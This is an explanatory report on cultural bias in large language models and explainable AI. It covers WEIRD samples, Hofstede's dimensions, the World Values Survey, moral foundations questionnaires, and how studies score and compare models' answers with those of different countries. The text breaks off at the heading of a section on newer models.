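# Cultural bias in large language models and in explainable AI research: evidence from moral questionnaires and systematic reviews

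## Culture, moral questionnaires and explainable AI: the background

In research on artificial intelligence, cultural bias means that an AI system's answers, or the samples and assumptions on which a research field relies, systematically fit some cultural groups better than others. Some researchers study whose moral values are expressed by large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They give a model the same questionnaires that psychologists have given to people in many countries, and compare the answers. Other researchers study explainable AI (XAI), a group of methods that give people reasons for an AI system's outputs, to find out on whom those methods have been tested. Their evidence comes mostly from reviews that record who took part in published user studies.

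Both lines of work borrow their concepts from cross-cultural psychology, where researchers still disagree about what a culture is and how to measure one. Those disagreements affect how much a reader can conclude from results such as a chart that places a chatbot closer to one country than to another.

### The WEIRD critique

WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the populations that most psychological research has sampled. The term comes from Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan's *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010). The paper cites an earlier count of participants in studies from the top journals of six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. Of these participants, 68% came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which held about 12% of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology,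 67% of the American samples consisted solely of undergraduates on psychology courses.

A narrow sample does little harm if researchers keep their conclusions equally narrow, but papers routinely reported findings about "people" or "humans" without any caution about who had taken part. Henrich and colleagues allowed that such generalizations might be safe if a trait varied little across populations, or if the sample sat near the middle of the human range. They then compared populations on visual perception, fairness, cooperation, moral reasoning and several other domains, and concluded that WEIRD participants are frequent outliers. A study from the 1960s found that even the strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal, differed between societies.

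The critique is more limited than its later uses suggest. Henrich and colleagues expected people everywhere to share much of their psychology, and took no position on whether the differences they found were cultural, environmental or genetic. They also left personal values and personality out of the review, because psychologists already expect those to vary. The critique therefore applies more closely to explainable AI than to moral questionnaires. A designer who tests an explanation on American volunteers and reports that "users" understand it makes the inference that Henrich and colleagues criticized. Moral questionnaires are designed to record variation, and in studies that give them to models, "WEIRD" mainly describes which populations a model's answers resemble.

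Baumard and Sperber (2010) raised an objection in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, published alongside the original article. They agreed that the imbalance in recruitment was damaging but doubted some of the cross-cultural differences. In economic games, for example, where participants typically divide or exchange money, people in different places may have played differently because they understood the situation differently, rather than because of any deep psychological difference. The same concern applies to questionnaires used in different countries.

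Societies can also be more or less WEIRD. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) criticise sorting societies into two groups and instead place them on a continuum by their cultural distance from the United States.

### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

*Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) uses a standard definition of culture: the attitudes, values, beliefs and behaviours that a group shares and passes from one generation to the next. National borders are not part of this definition, but researchers use countries to stand in for cultures because international surveys sample by country and a country's name is easy to put into a prompt, the text a user gives a language model.

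Bradley Kirkman, Vas Taras and Piers Steel pooled 558 studies of work-related values covering 32 countries. According to Cultural Detective's *Biggest Culture Gaps Within Not Between Countries*, they found that over 80% of the differences in values lay within countries. *A New Way to Look at the Data*, a paper on similarities between groups, cites findings of an even higher share, with values and personality traits varying 9 to 15 times as much within countries as between them. On either figure, two people picked at random from one country will differ, on average, almost as much as two people from different countries.

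Country averages can still differ reliably, and most comparisons with language models use them. But an average is a poor guide to what any particular Nigerian or Dane believes, and country may not be the best way to group people. Atari and colleagues found that religious differences in moral values were larger than national ones, so a study that grouped respondents by faith and religious practice could find quite different patterns.

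Individualism and collectivism are the most familiar traits that researchers attribute to whole countries. Geert Hofstede's *The 6-D model of national culture* defines individualism as the extent to which people feel independent rather than interdependent as members of larger wholes. People in individualist societies expect one another to make their own choices, while in collectivist societies the group largely determines a person's place in life. The terms do not describe how selfish or warm people are. Peters and Carman cite recent studies in which WEIRD countries were predominantly individualist and non-WEIRD countries predominantly collectivist, but they warn that both groups of countries have mixed populations and that the categories can become stereotypes.

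Individualism and collectivism also vary within countries. *Where You Are Is Who You Are?* reports that in the United States, the Deep South scored higher on collectivism, while the Great Plains and the Mountain West scored higher on individualism. National scores also change. Hofstede's index long gave the United States 91 out of 100 for individualism, against 20 for China. In 2023 The Culture Factor, the consultancy behind *Frequently asked questions*, published revised scores in which the American figure fell sharply. The consultancy suggests that rising inequality may have contributed, but also that the old figure may have been too high. Hofstede's first data came from surveys inside IBM between 1967 and 1973, and the American respondents were mostly white, whereas the newer sample followed the census. If this difference in samples explains the drop, the old American score mainly described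 white IBM employees.

Hofstede's model has five further dimensions:

- Power distance is the degree to which less powerful people accept an unequal distribution of power.
- Masculinity, which The Culture Factor has renamed "motivation towards achievement and success", concerns toughness and open competition.
- Uncertainty avoidance is anxiety in the face of the unknown.
- Long-term orientation means treating the world as changing and preparing for it.
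- Indulgence means approving of acting on one's impulses.

Each of Hofstede's cultural dimensions is scored roughly from 0 to 100, and a country's score is meaningful only in comparison with another country's. Hofstede calls the resulting world maps rough "climate maps", and they are reliable only at about that level of detail.

### The World Values Survey and its map

Studies of language models often use the World Values Survey (WVS) as their human baseline. Since 1981, more than 450,000 people in 120 countries have answered its questions on subjects from religion and national identity to trust, democracy and gender equality, according to the UK World Values Survey's *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. The data are free to use. The survey's eighth wave began in January 2024, and the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)* lists its planned dates as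 2024 to 2026.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed a way to condense the answers into a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects the importance of religion. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. *Inglehart's values* lists the few survey questions used for each axis. For the first, respondents say how important God is in their lives, whether abortion can be justified, how proud they are of their nationality, whether more respect for authority would be good, and which qualities children should learn at home. The second uses questions about happiness, willingness to sign a petition, acceptance of homosexuality, trust in other people, and the choice between national priorities such as order and free speech.

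Ten indicators can therefore place a country, or a chatbot, on the map. Countries' positions relative to one another have been very stable since the early 1980s. The survey's commentary is more contestable because it adds a moral judgement to the measurements. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the drift of richer and better-educated populations towards secular and self-expressive values as an "emancipatory moral progression". Placing a model in the secular, self-expressive corner of the map describes its answers but doesn't establish that they are better.

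### Moral foundations theory

Moral foundations theory is narrower than the WVS, which covers a wide range of beliefs. It holds that moral judgement rests on several distinct concerns, which people and cultures weigh differently. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004 after reviewing work in evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology. In the UK World Values Survey's *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, Atari and Haidt break the theory into four claims: the moral mind has a "first draft" before experience; growing up in a culture edits that draft; moral intuitions come before reasoning; and there are several foundations because social life posed several recurring problems over human evolution.

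The original moral foundations were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Secular Western readers tend to find purity the strangest. Atari and colleagues give an example from research among Brahmins in India, who considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Nobody is harmed or cheated, so a theory based only on harm and fairness does not easily explain why the act seems wrong. *Culture and morality* (Wu, Ma-Kellams and colleagues, 2025) describes similar evidence from research in which Westerners more often classed harmful acts such as murder as immoral, while Chinese participants more often used the word for uncivilised behaviour such as disrespecting one's parents.

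The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire, published in 2011, had 30 items in two parts. In one part, people rated how relevant various considerations were to their moral thinking, and in the other they agreed or disagreed with moral statements. Hundreds of studies used it, but much of the data behind it came from North American and English-speaking participants, and it worked poorly elsewhere. A test of a shortened version in 27 countries found that it lacked measurement invariance, meaning that it did not measure the same thing in the same way in every group. Without measurement invariance, a gap between two countries' scores may reflect how people use the questions more than it reflects their morals. A comparison of Iran and the United States had the same problem. One study found the shortened version stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies, but it used the two-category division that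 Atari and colleagues reject. The purity scale was also flawed because one item asked whether God would approve of an act, and so partly measured whether the respondent was religious.

Atari and colleagues considered more than one country at every stage of developing the replacement, the MFQ-2. They wrote 116 candidate statements and tried them in the United States and India, then tested shorter lists with Iranian, Ecuadorian and Chinese participants as well. They gave the last 50 candidates to 3,902 people in 19 populations and kept 36, six for each of six foundations. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"), and each foundation's score is the average of its six ratings.

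| Foundation | Concern | Subjects of some items |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding physical and emotional harm to others | Compassion, comforting people |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | Incomes, shared rewards |
| Proportionality | Reward according to merit or contribution | Pay rises, punishing cheats |
| Loyalty | Cooperation within one's group, competition with others | Country, community, team |
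| Authority | Deference to legitimate authority, defence of tradition | Parents, elders, strong leaders |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | Chastity, foul language |

A typical purity item reads, "I believe chastity is an important virtue." Papers on language models do not always describe the MFQ-2 correctly. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) lists a single fairness foundation and one for liberty, but the questionnaire has neither. Atari and colleagues mention liberty only as a candidate foundation that still lacks a measure valid across cultures.

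The largest change to the theory was the division of fairness. Critics had complained that the theory neglected concern about equality, and other psychologists had shown that beliefs about fair distribution come in two separable kinds. The two items below show the difference:

- Equality: "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income."
- Proportionality: "I think people should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute."

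Equality and proportionality are both about fairness, but many people who endorse one would reject the other. If one respondent averages 5 on equality and 2 on proportionality, and another the reverse, a combined fairness scale would give both of them 3.5, hiding the difference between them. A person can also want effort rewarded and still care about reducing inequality, so the two concerns are not opposite ends of one scale. Liberals tend to put more weight on equality and conservatives on proportionality. Atari and colleagues mapped how strongly the six foundations relate to one another in each population, and found equality more central in WEIRD populations and proportionality more influential in less-WEIRD ones.

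On average, people in less-WEIRD populations also endorsed loyalty and purity more strongly, most clearly in Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Morocco. A language model that rates purity low is therefore closer to WEIRD populations on one of the scales where human populations differ widely.

Atari and colleagues report that the MFQ-2 meets the standard of measurement invariance that its predecessor failed. Their samples, however, included only people with enough education to complete an online survey, and no one from the small-scale subsistence societies that feature in the WEIRD critique.

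### How a language model is trained

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual text more probable. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage but is an unreliable assistant, so developers train it further on examples of good answers, and then on human feedback. In a common version of this last step, people compare two answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers tune the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Some developers now replace part of the human judging with an AI system that applies written principles.

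Culture can enter at each of these points. Some languages and countries supply far more of the text than others. The people who compare answers have their own tastes and follow instructions written by others, and an instruction to prefer tolerant, non-judgemental replies could by itself lower a model's purity score. Münker suspects both the training data and the later tuning, but the study compared finished models, whose answers cannot show which stage produced them.

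### What explainable AI shows its users

Many AI systems that help with consequential decisions are too complex for even their developers to understand fully. Explainable AI tries to make their outputs intelligible. Sometimes this means choosing a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree. For lay users it more often means a post-hoc explanation, produced by a separate method after the model has been trained. This may be a list of feature importance scores, showing for instance that income counted towards a loan and existing debts against it. For an image, it may be a saliency map, a coloured overlay on the regions that most influenced the result. It may also be a sentence, as in a learning program quoted by Peters and Carman that justifies its choice of exercise with the words "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" All of these refer to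 something inside the system, and it is an open question whether people everywhere want that kind of reason.

Researchers run user studies to find out whether an explanation works for the people who receive it. They show participants an AI system's decisions with one or more kinds of explanation, then measure how well participants understood the system, how much they trusted it, whether they were satisfied, or whether they made better decisions with its help. Some studies recruit experts such as doctors, and others recruit members of the public. Peters and Carman included in their review any study that surveyed more than five people about AI-generated explanations of AI decisions, and excluded papers that only introduced a new technique.

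## How a moral questionnaire is given to a language model and scored

Researchers can give a language model the MFQ-2 statements and ask for the same ratings they ask of people. They can also prompt the model for the answers of almost anybody, whereas people filling in the questionnaire answer only for themselves.

### Four tasks

Studies put an item such as "I believe chastity is an important virtue" to a model in four ways:

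| Task | What the prompt asks | What the answers can show |
|---|---|---|
| Default answer | How well the statement describes "you", with no country or identity named | Which values the model expresses when the user gives no context |
| Country persona | The same question, after an instruction to answer as a person from Egypt | Whether naming a country moves the answers, and in the right direction |
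| Country estimate | How the average person in Egypt would rate the statement | How accurate the model's information about Egypt is |
| Another language | The default question in Arabic | Whether the language of the prompt changes the answers |

Results from the last task are the easiest to over-interpret. Arabic, for example, is the main language of many countries, so an Arabic prompt doesn't point to any one of them. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which gave models the older questionnaire in six languages, treats the resulting profiles as a supplementary check rather than direct evidence of a model's moral orientation.

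Giving a model a country persona is a different task from asking it to estimate a country's answers, though reports often discuss the two together. Münker used personas, while Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, collected estimates. If two such studies disagree, the difference in task may be the reason.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested the difference on 59 economics questions from an American opinion survey. They compared the pretrained versions of three open models (Qwen3-14B, Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3-32B) with the versions that developers had trained further as assistants. The pretrained versions were better at answering as members of a group. The assistants were generally better at predicting how a group's answers would divide, but when they answered as group members, the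 differences between groups were roughly twice their real size. The groups were Americans sorted by party, ideology, income and religion, so the study offers only indirect evidence about countries.

A model can also hold information about a country that its answers don't express. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, tested Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B on World Values Survey questions for 66 countries and regions. They recorded the probability each model gave each answer option, which determines the option it picks. They also asked the models to write out the percentage of people in each country or region who would choose each option. The most likely answer differed between the two methods on 37% of questions. The written percentages were closer to the real spread of opinion, but the options with the highest written percentages were about as accurate as the options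 the models picked. The information the models failed to express was mostly about how opinion divides within a country, and less about which opinion is most common there.

In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models described a population's answers more accurately than they reproduced them through repeated sampling. But Centaur-70B, which the benchmark classes as a "behavior foundation model", came second at reproducing the answers and last at describing them. Models that did well at one task usually did well at the other, but a model that estimates a country's answers accurately may still reproduce them poorly when asked to answer as someone from that country.

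### Obtaining a rating

For each country persona, Münker added little more than the country's name to the questionnaire's instruction, to avoid giving the model his own ideas about the country's culture. A longer description might produce a more accurate persona, but some of that accuracy would come from the researcher rather than the model.

Chatbots tend to answer moral questions with a paragraph or a disclaimer that they have no personal opinions, so researchers have to make them give a rating. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) told 15 models to begin with a whole number and then explain it, so that a program could extract the number. They sent each item in a separate request, which prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones.

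Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, imposed stricter rules on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo. The prompt banned explanations, apologies, disclaimers, particular words such as "cannot" and "however", and "any negative sentences on the subject of the prompt". The last rule could have raised the scores, because the label for the lowest rating, "Does not describe me at all", is a negative sentence.

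Forced ratings make models easy to compare, but ordinary users rarely require a model to give one. Someone who asks a chatbot about chastity will probably get a discussion of different views, which may not reflect the rating of 2 that the same model gives under Aksoy's rules.

Earlier models needed more elaborate workarounds:

- *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) simplified the older questionnaire's wording and removed negations, which the models handled badly. Where this reversed a statement's meaning, the researchers reversed the sign of the score. They acknowledged that the rewording may have changed what some statements implied.
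- *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) included a sample answer in the prompt, rating the relevance of "The sky is blue" to right and wrong. Since a model might simply copy the sample rating, the researchers used each of the six possible ratings in turn. They scored the item by majority vote.
- Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, avoided generated answers altogether. They used models that classify text, and took the probability each model assigned to every answer option. They left out GPT-3 and GPT-4, partly because generated answers vary from run to run.

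### Refusals and missing answers

Some models refuse to answer even under strict instructions. Costa and colleagues repeated failed requests, then accepted replies in which the number came later in the text. If a model still refused even one item for a persona, they dropped that persona from the model's results. This rule was reasonable because their calculation needed a complete table, but refusals are unlikely to be random. A model may refuse most often when the persona is extreme, and dropping those personas would then make its answers look more moderate than the full set would.

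Unanswered items can also shift a foundation score. Suppose a model rates the six purity items 3, 3, 2, 1, 3 and 3, for an average of 2.5. The rating of 1 is for the item about feeling uneasy over an acquaintance's harmless sexual fetish. If the model instead refuses to rate that item and the researcher averages the other five ratings, the purity score rises to 2.8.

Papers should report how many answers were missing. In Münker's paper, the results of several statistical tests for Llama 3.3 70B are blank. The text attributes the blanks to answers that hardly varied, but the table caption attributes them to too few valid answers. The blanks would be a finding about the model if its answers hardly varied, but a failure to collect data if too few answers were valid.

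### From items to foundation scores

Once the ratings are complete, the arithmetic is simple: average the six items for each foundation, then average over the runs. (The key printed in Münker's paper lists "Care" twice. The second set of items is the one for authority.)

Scores from different versions of the questionnaire are not directly comparable. Costa and colleagues used the MFQ-2's predecessor, with ratings from 0 to 5 and a midpoint of 2.5. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) adds up the six items instead of averaging them, so totals range from 6 to 36, with a midpoint of 21. The midpoint on the MFQ-2 is 3. Rescaling would put the scores on the same range, but the old and new questionnaires contain different questions.

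### Temperature and repeated runs

The same prompt can produce a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next. A language model gives every possible next word fragment a numerical score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one fragment at random. Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the highest score. If z₁ to z₅ are the model's scores for the digits 1 to 5, the probability of digit n at temperature T is:

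p(n) = exp(zₙ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z₅ / T))

Suppose the score for 4 is one unit higher than the score for 3, and the other digits score far lower. At a temperature of 1, the model answers 4 in about 73% of runs and 3 in about 27%. At a temperature of 2, the split is 62% to 38%. At 0.1, the model answers 3 about once in 22,000 runs. Some researchers use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable fragment instead of drawing one at random.

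The spread of a model's answers over repeated runs depends partly on a setting that the researcher chose. Answers within a country vary because people there differ in age, faith, politics and experience. A hundred runs of one model are therefore more like one person answering the same question a hundred times than a hundred people answering it once.

Costa and colleagues measured how much each model's answers varied on a scale from 0 to 5, at a temperature of 0.1. When they repeated the same item with the same persona, the average standard deviation ranged from about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.31 for DeepSeek V3. When they changed the persona, it ranged from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the variation therefore came from the personas. The variation across personas doesn't estimate the variation in any real population, because the 100 personas were written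 descriptions and not a representative sample of a country.

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers vary more, but not in the way human answers do. Grief-Albert and colleagues ran their assistant models at a temperature of 1.5, and the answers were still 8 to 14 times as similar in wording as those of the pretrained versions. Asking the model directly for the spread of human answers seems to work better. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) reports that asking for standard deviations and response proportions recovered the range of human answers better than common strategies did.

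In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) treated each conversation with a model as one respondent. Each conversation covered 143 questions from the World Values Survey, so the study could check whether answers to different questions were correlated as they are in people. For instance, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The study tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their correlation patterns were further from those of every human population than the human populations' patterns were from one another, and their answers were often too strongly correlated. This is evidence against treating a model's runs as respondents, even when their average answers match people's.

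Repeating the question still gives a better estimate of the model's own average. Libovický needed about 100 runs for a stable comparison of averages at a temperature of 0.7, whereas most earlier studies had used between one and ten. Greedy decoding was a poor substitute for repeated runs. With LLaMA 3 8B and a prompt that asked only for a number, it increased the average squared difference between the model's answers and American answers from 0.073 to 0.098, with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

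More runs can make a small difference statistically significant without making it important. In Aksoy's study, GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 2.66 on equality across four languages and 2.74 across the other four. With 400 runs in each group, the 0.08 gap was statistically significant by the usual test. Aksoy also tested the runs against 100 human respondents per language as though both were samples of individuals. That test doesn't distinguish uncertainty about a human population from uncertainty about one model under one prompt.

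### Comparing the scores with a country's

The human data in the comparison are usually six country averages. Zewail and colleagues drew theirs from 90,802 people in 48 countries. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the team reweighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes, and asked the models each question ten times. An online survey may over-represent educated people, and reweighting by age and sex can't remove that skew.

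Researchers then need a measure of how far the model's six scores, m₁ to m₆, are from the country's, h₁ to h₆. The mean absolute difference is the average size of the six gaps:

Mean absolute difference = (|m₁ − h₁| + … + |m₆ − h₆|) / 6

A mean absolute difference on a scale from 1 to 5 cannot exceed 4. Münker reports a "mean absolute difference" of 4.79 for one model and country, so the figure must be either an error or some other measure.

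Euclidean distance, which Zewail and colleagues used, treats the two profiles as points in a space with six dimensions and measures the straight line between them:

Euclidean distance = √((m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₆ − h₆)²)

The largest possible Euclidean distance is 4√6, or about 9.8. Because the gaps are squared, one large gap can count for more than several small ones. The distance is also larger than the mean difference; if every gap is 0.5, the distance is 1.22.

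Correlation measures whether the model scores high on the foundations where the country scores high. With m̄ and h̄ as the averages of each set of six scores, and each sum (Σ) running over the six foundations, it is:

r = Σ(mᵢ − m̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √(Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²)

The result runs from −1 to 1 and ignores whether the model's ratings are too high or too low overall.

The measures can disagree. In an invented example, Model A scores exactly 0.5 above the human average on every foundation, while Model B scores 3.7 on every foundation.

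| | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Mean difference | Euclidean distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | – | – | – |
| Model A | 4.5 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1 |
| Model B | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.30 | 1.01 | Undefined |

Model B's gaps are 0.3, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.30. Both distance measures place it closer to the country than Model A, yet its answers contain no information about which concerns matter more there. It is close because its constant score, 3.7, happens to be the average of the six human scores. Its correlation is undefined because scores that don't vary make the denominator of the formula zero. Model A reproduces the country's pattern perfectly and may just use the upper part of the scale more freely.

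Correlation can also overstate how closely a model matches human scores, because with only six points, one foundation can determine the result. Suppose a third model answers 2 for equality and 4 for everything else. Its correlation with the human scores is 0.98, almost entirely because it rates equality lower than the rest. The same answers would correlate well with the scores from any other country where equality is far below the other foundations.

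Liu and colleagues found a real example of Model B. When they asked OLMo-3.1-32B for percentages without naming a country, its answers matched Mongolia's second best among the 66 countries and regions, although its training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian respondents split almost evenly across the answer options, so any model that spread its percentages evenly would score well. Liu and colleagues don't rule out some real agreement, but the score cannot establish it.

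Scoring an uninformative answer alongside the model is a useful safeguard. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) scored an even split across the options, which predicted human opinion better than the models' own answer probabilities did. For claims about homogenisation, researchers also need to compare countries with one another. A model that gave Model B's answers for every country might be fairly close to each of them, yet show no differences between them.

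## Whose answers a model's default answers resemble

When the prompt names no country, most language models answer value surveys more like people in the United States and other rich Western countries than like people elsewhere. Results from moral questionnaires are less consistent. Older models tended to show a conservative moral profile, while newer models showed a liberal one.

### Answers to the World Values Survey

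In 2023, AI companies and psychologists often compared language models with "humans" without saying which humans they meant. Atari, Xue and colleagues objected to this in *Which Humans?* (2023). They put questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey to a model, 1,000 times each, and compared its answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The paper calls the model only "GPT", but *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on evaluating generative AI, lists it as GPT-3.5. OpenAI has since replaced that model several times, so the result is historical.

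Atari and colleagues grouped the nations and the model by their overall similarity on 262 variables. The model was most similar to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the least similar. They also ran a principal component analysis, which condenses many variables into a few components that capture most of the variation. The model was an outlier among the nations on two of the first 20 components.

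In the main test, the researchers correlated each nation's average human answers with the model's answers across all the variables, which gave one number for how well the model matched that nation. They then correlated those numbers with each nation's cultural distance from the United States, a published measure that covered 49 of the nations. The correlation was −0.70, so the model's answers matched people less well the further their culture was from the American one. Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in similarity (0.70² = 0.49).

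Similarity also rose with national income per person and with the United Nations' Human Development Index. Both correlations were 0.85, stronger than the correlation with cultural distance. The model may therefore have resembled people in rich, developed countries in general rather than Americans in particular. Wealth and cultural closeness to the United States overlap too much for these correlations to separate them.

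The same paper tested ways of thinking as well as values. In one task, a person sees three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picks the two that are most closely related. People in WEIRD populations more often pair "hair" with "beard", two things in the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair "hair" with "shampoo", two things used together. Among 31 populations, the model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In another task, the model listed ten ways an "average person" might complete the sentence "I am…". It favoured personal characteristics over family ties and social roles, as WEIRD respondents do, although most of the world's people are not WEIRD.

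Later studies found a similar tilt in newer models. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave 20 models 19 survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are ever justifiable. The models included Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Five models, including Claude Opus 4, refused at least one question on every attempt, and the researchers excluded them from this comparison. The other 15 all answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

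A few questions accounted for much of that gap. The models and the American respondents rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and rated corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits as less justifiable. Haslett and colleagues compared only two countries, however, so they couldn't check whether similarity still falls steadily with distance from the United States. A model's answers could be closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people, and closer still to those of Swedes.

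Studies that use Hofstede's questionnaire call for more caution. The formula for each of his dimensions contains a constant that the researcher chooses, so adding 30 points to a model's score would bring it closer to some countries' scores without changing any of the model's answers. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) therefore warns, citing Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, that the data don't determine the distance between a model's scores and published country scores. It also says that value surveys have repeatedly found a resemblance to the United States or other Western countries. One exception, a study by Masoud and colleagues in which GPT-4 matched Chinese values better than American ones, is hard to interpret because it used Hofstede's questionnaire.

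### Answers to Schwartz's values questionnaire

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values covers more than morality. It distinguishes ten values, including power, achievement, security, tradition, self-direction and universalism (tolerance and concern for all people and for nature). The current questionnaire has 57 short descriptions of a person, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much they resemble each one. Researchers then subtract each respondent's average rating from their scores to show which values matter most to that respondent relative to their other values.

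In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024), Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues gave this questionnaire to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023 and compared the scores with those of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. All four models scored above the middle of the human range on universalism and below it on achievement and power. All except GPT-3.5 also scored above it on self-direction. The models' scores differed on benevolence and conformity.

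Hadar-Shoval and colleagues regard this profile as typical of modern Western liberalism. The profile fits that description, but they compared the models with the middle of the 49 groups and didn't test which group was nearest. Their prompt also asked each model to rate the personality its creators wanted it to have. A company is unlikely to want a chatbot that seeks power, so the low scores may partly reflect the image it wants for its product. The profile did predict the models' choices in two mental health dilemmas, where all four models chose universalism over power and self-direction over tradition in every run.

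Pellert and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to older models and got results very different from the profile the four chatbots share. Most of the older models scored low on most of the ten values, and one of them, a multilingual version of DeBERTa, had nearly the same score on all ten. Another scored relatively high on hedonism and stimulation, and a third on achievement. The moral questionnaires produced a similar split between older and newer models.

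### A conservative profile in older models

Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues, in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested four versions of GPT-3 and a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM. They presented the paper at a conference in November 2024, but the models date from before or around the release of ChatGPT. The researchers used the original questionnaire, with five foundations scored from 0 to 5. They added up the five gaps between a model's scores and a human group's average scores, instead of averaging the gaps.

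The human scores came from three earlier samples: 1,613 anonymous volunteers on a research website, 7,226 American college students and 478 South Korean college students. Each sample was divided into liberals, moderates and conservatives by how participants described themselves. For each sample, the table gives the nearest political group and the total gap.

| Model | Anonymous volunteers | American students | Korean students |
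|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Babbage | Conservative (3.23) | Conservative (2.60) | Conservative (3.30) |
| GPT-3 Curie | Conservative (4.77) | Moderate (3.75) | Conservative (3.50) |
| GPT-3 DaVinci2 | Conservative (1.23) | Conservative (2.57) | Conservative (2.57) |
| GPT-3 DaVinci3 | Conservative (2.77) | Moderate (2.62) | Moderate (1.82) |
| PaLM | Moderate (2.75) | Moderate (1.53) | Conservative (0.90) |

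Liberals were not the nearest group to any model in any of the three samples. But a model's nearest group often changed with the sample, and some margins were tiny. PaLM's total gap was 0.90 with Korean conservatives and 0.93 with Korean moderates, and DaVinci3's was 1.82 with Korean moderates and 1.83 with Korean liberals. The scores also don't show a consistently Western profile, since Curie, DaVinci3 and PaLM were each closer to one of the Korean groups than to any group in the other two samples.

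Abdulhai and colleagues also tested whether the profile was stable by placing 50 unrelated passages of dialogue from books before the questionnaire. DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores hardly changed, while its care and authority scores varied more. PaLM's scores were more stable overall. The researchers raised the possibility that the training data included completed copies of the questionnaire, mostly from conservatives, in which case the scores would be weak evidence about the models' other answers.

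Pellert and colleagues reached a similar result with a different kind of model. They tested relatives of BERT, a model Google released in 2018. Developers had trained these relatives to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the original questionnaire, the models' answers generally put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than those of politically moderate Americans. Their answers on a separate scale also showed little support for the idea that there are many gender identities. These models do not hold conversations, and their developers had not trained them to be agreeable assistants, so their scores are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

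### A liberal profile in newer models

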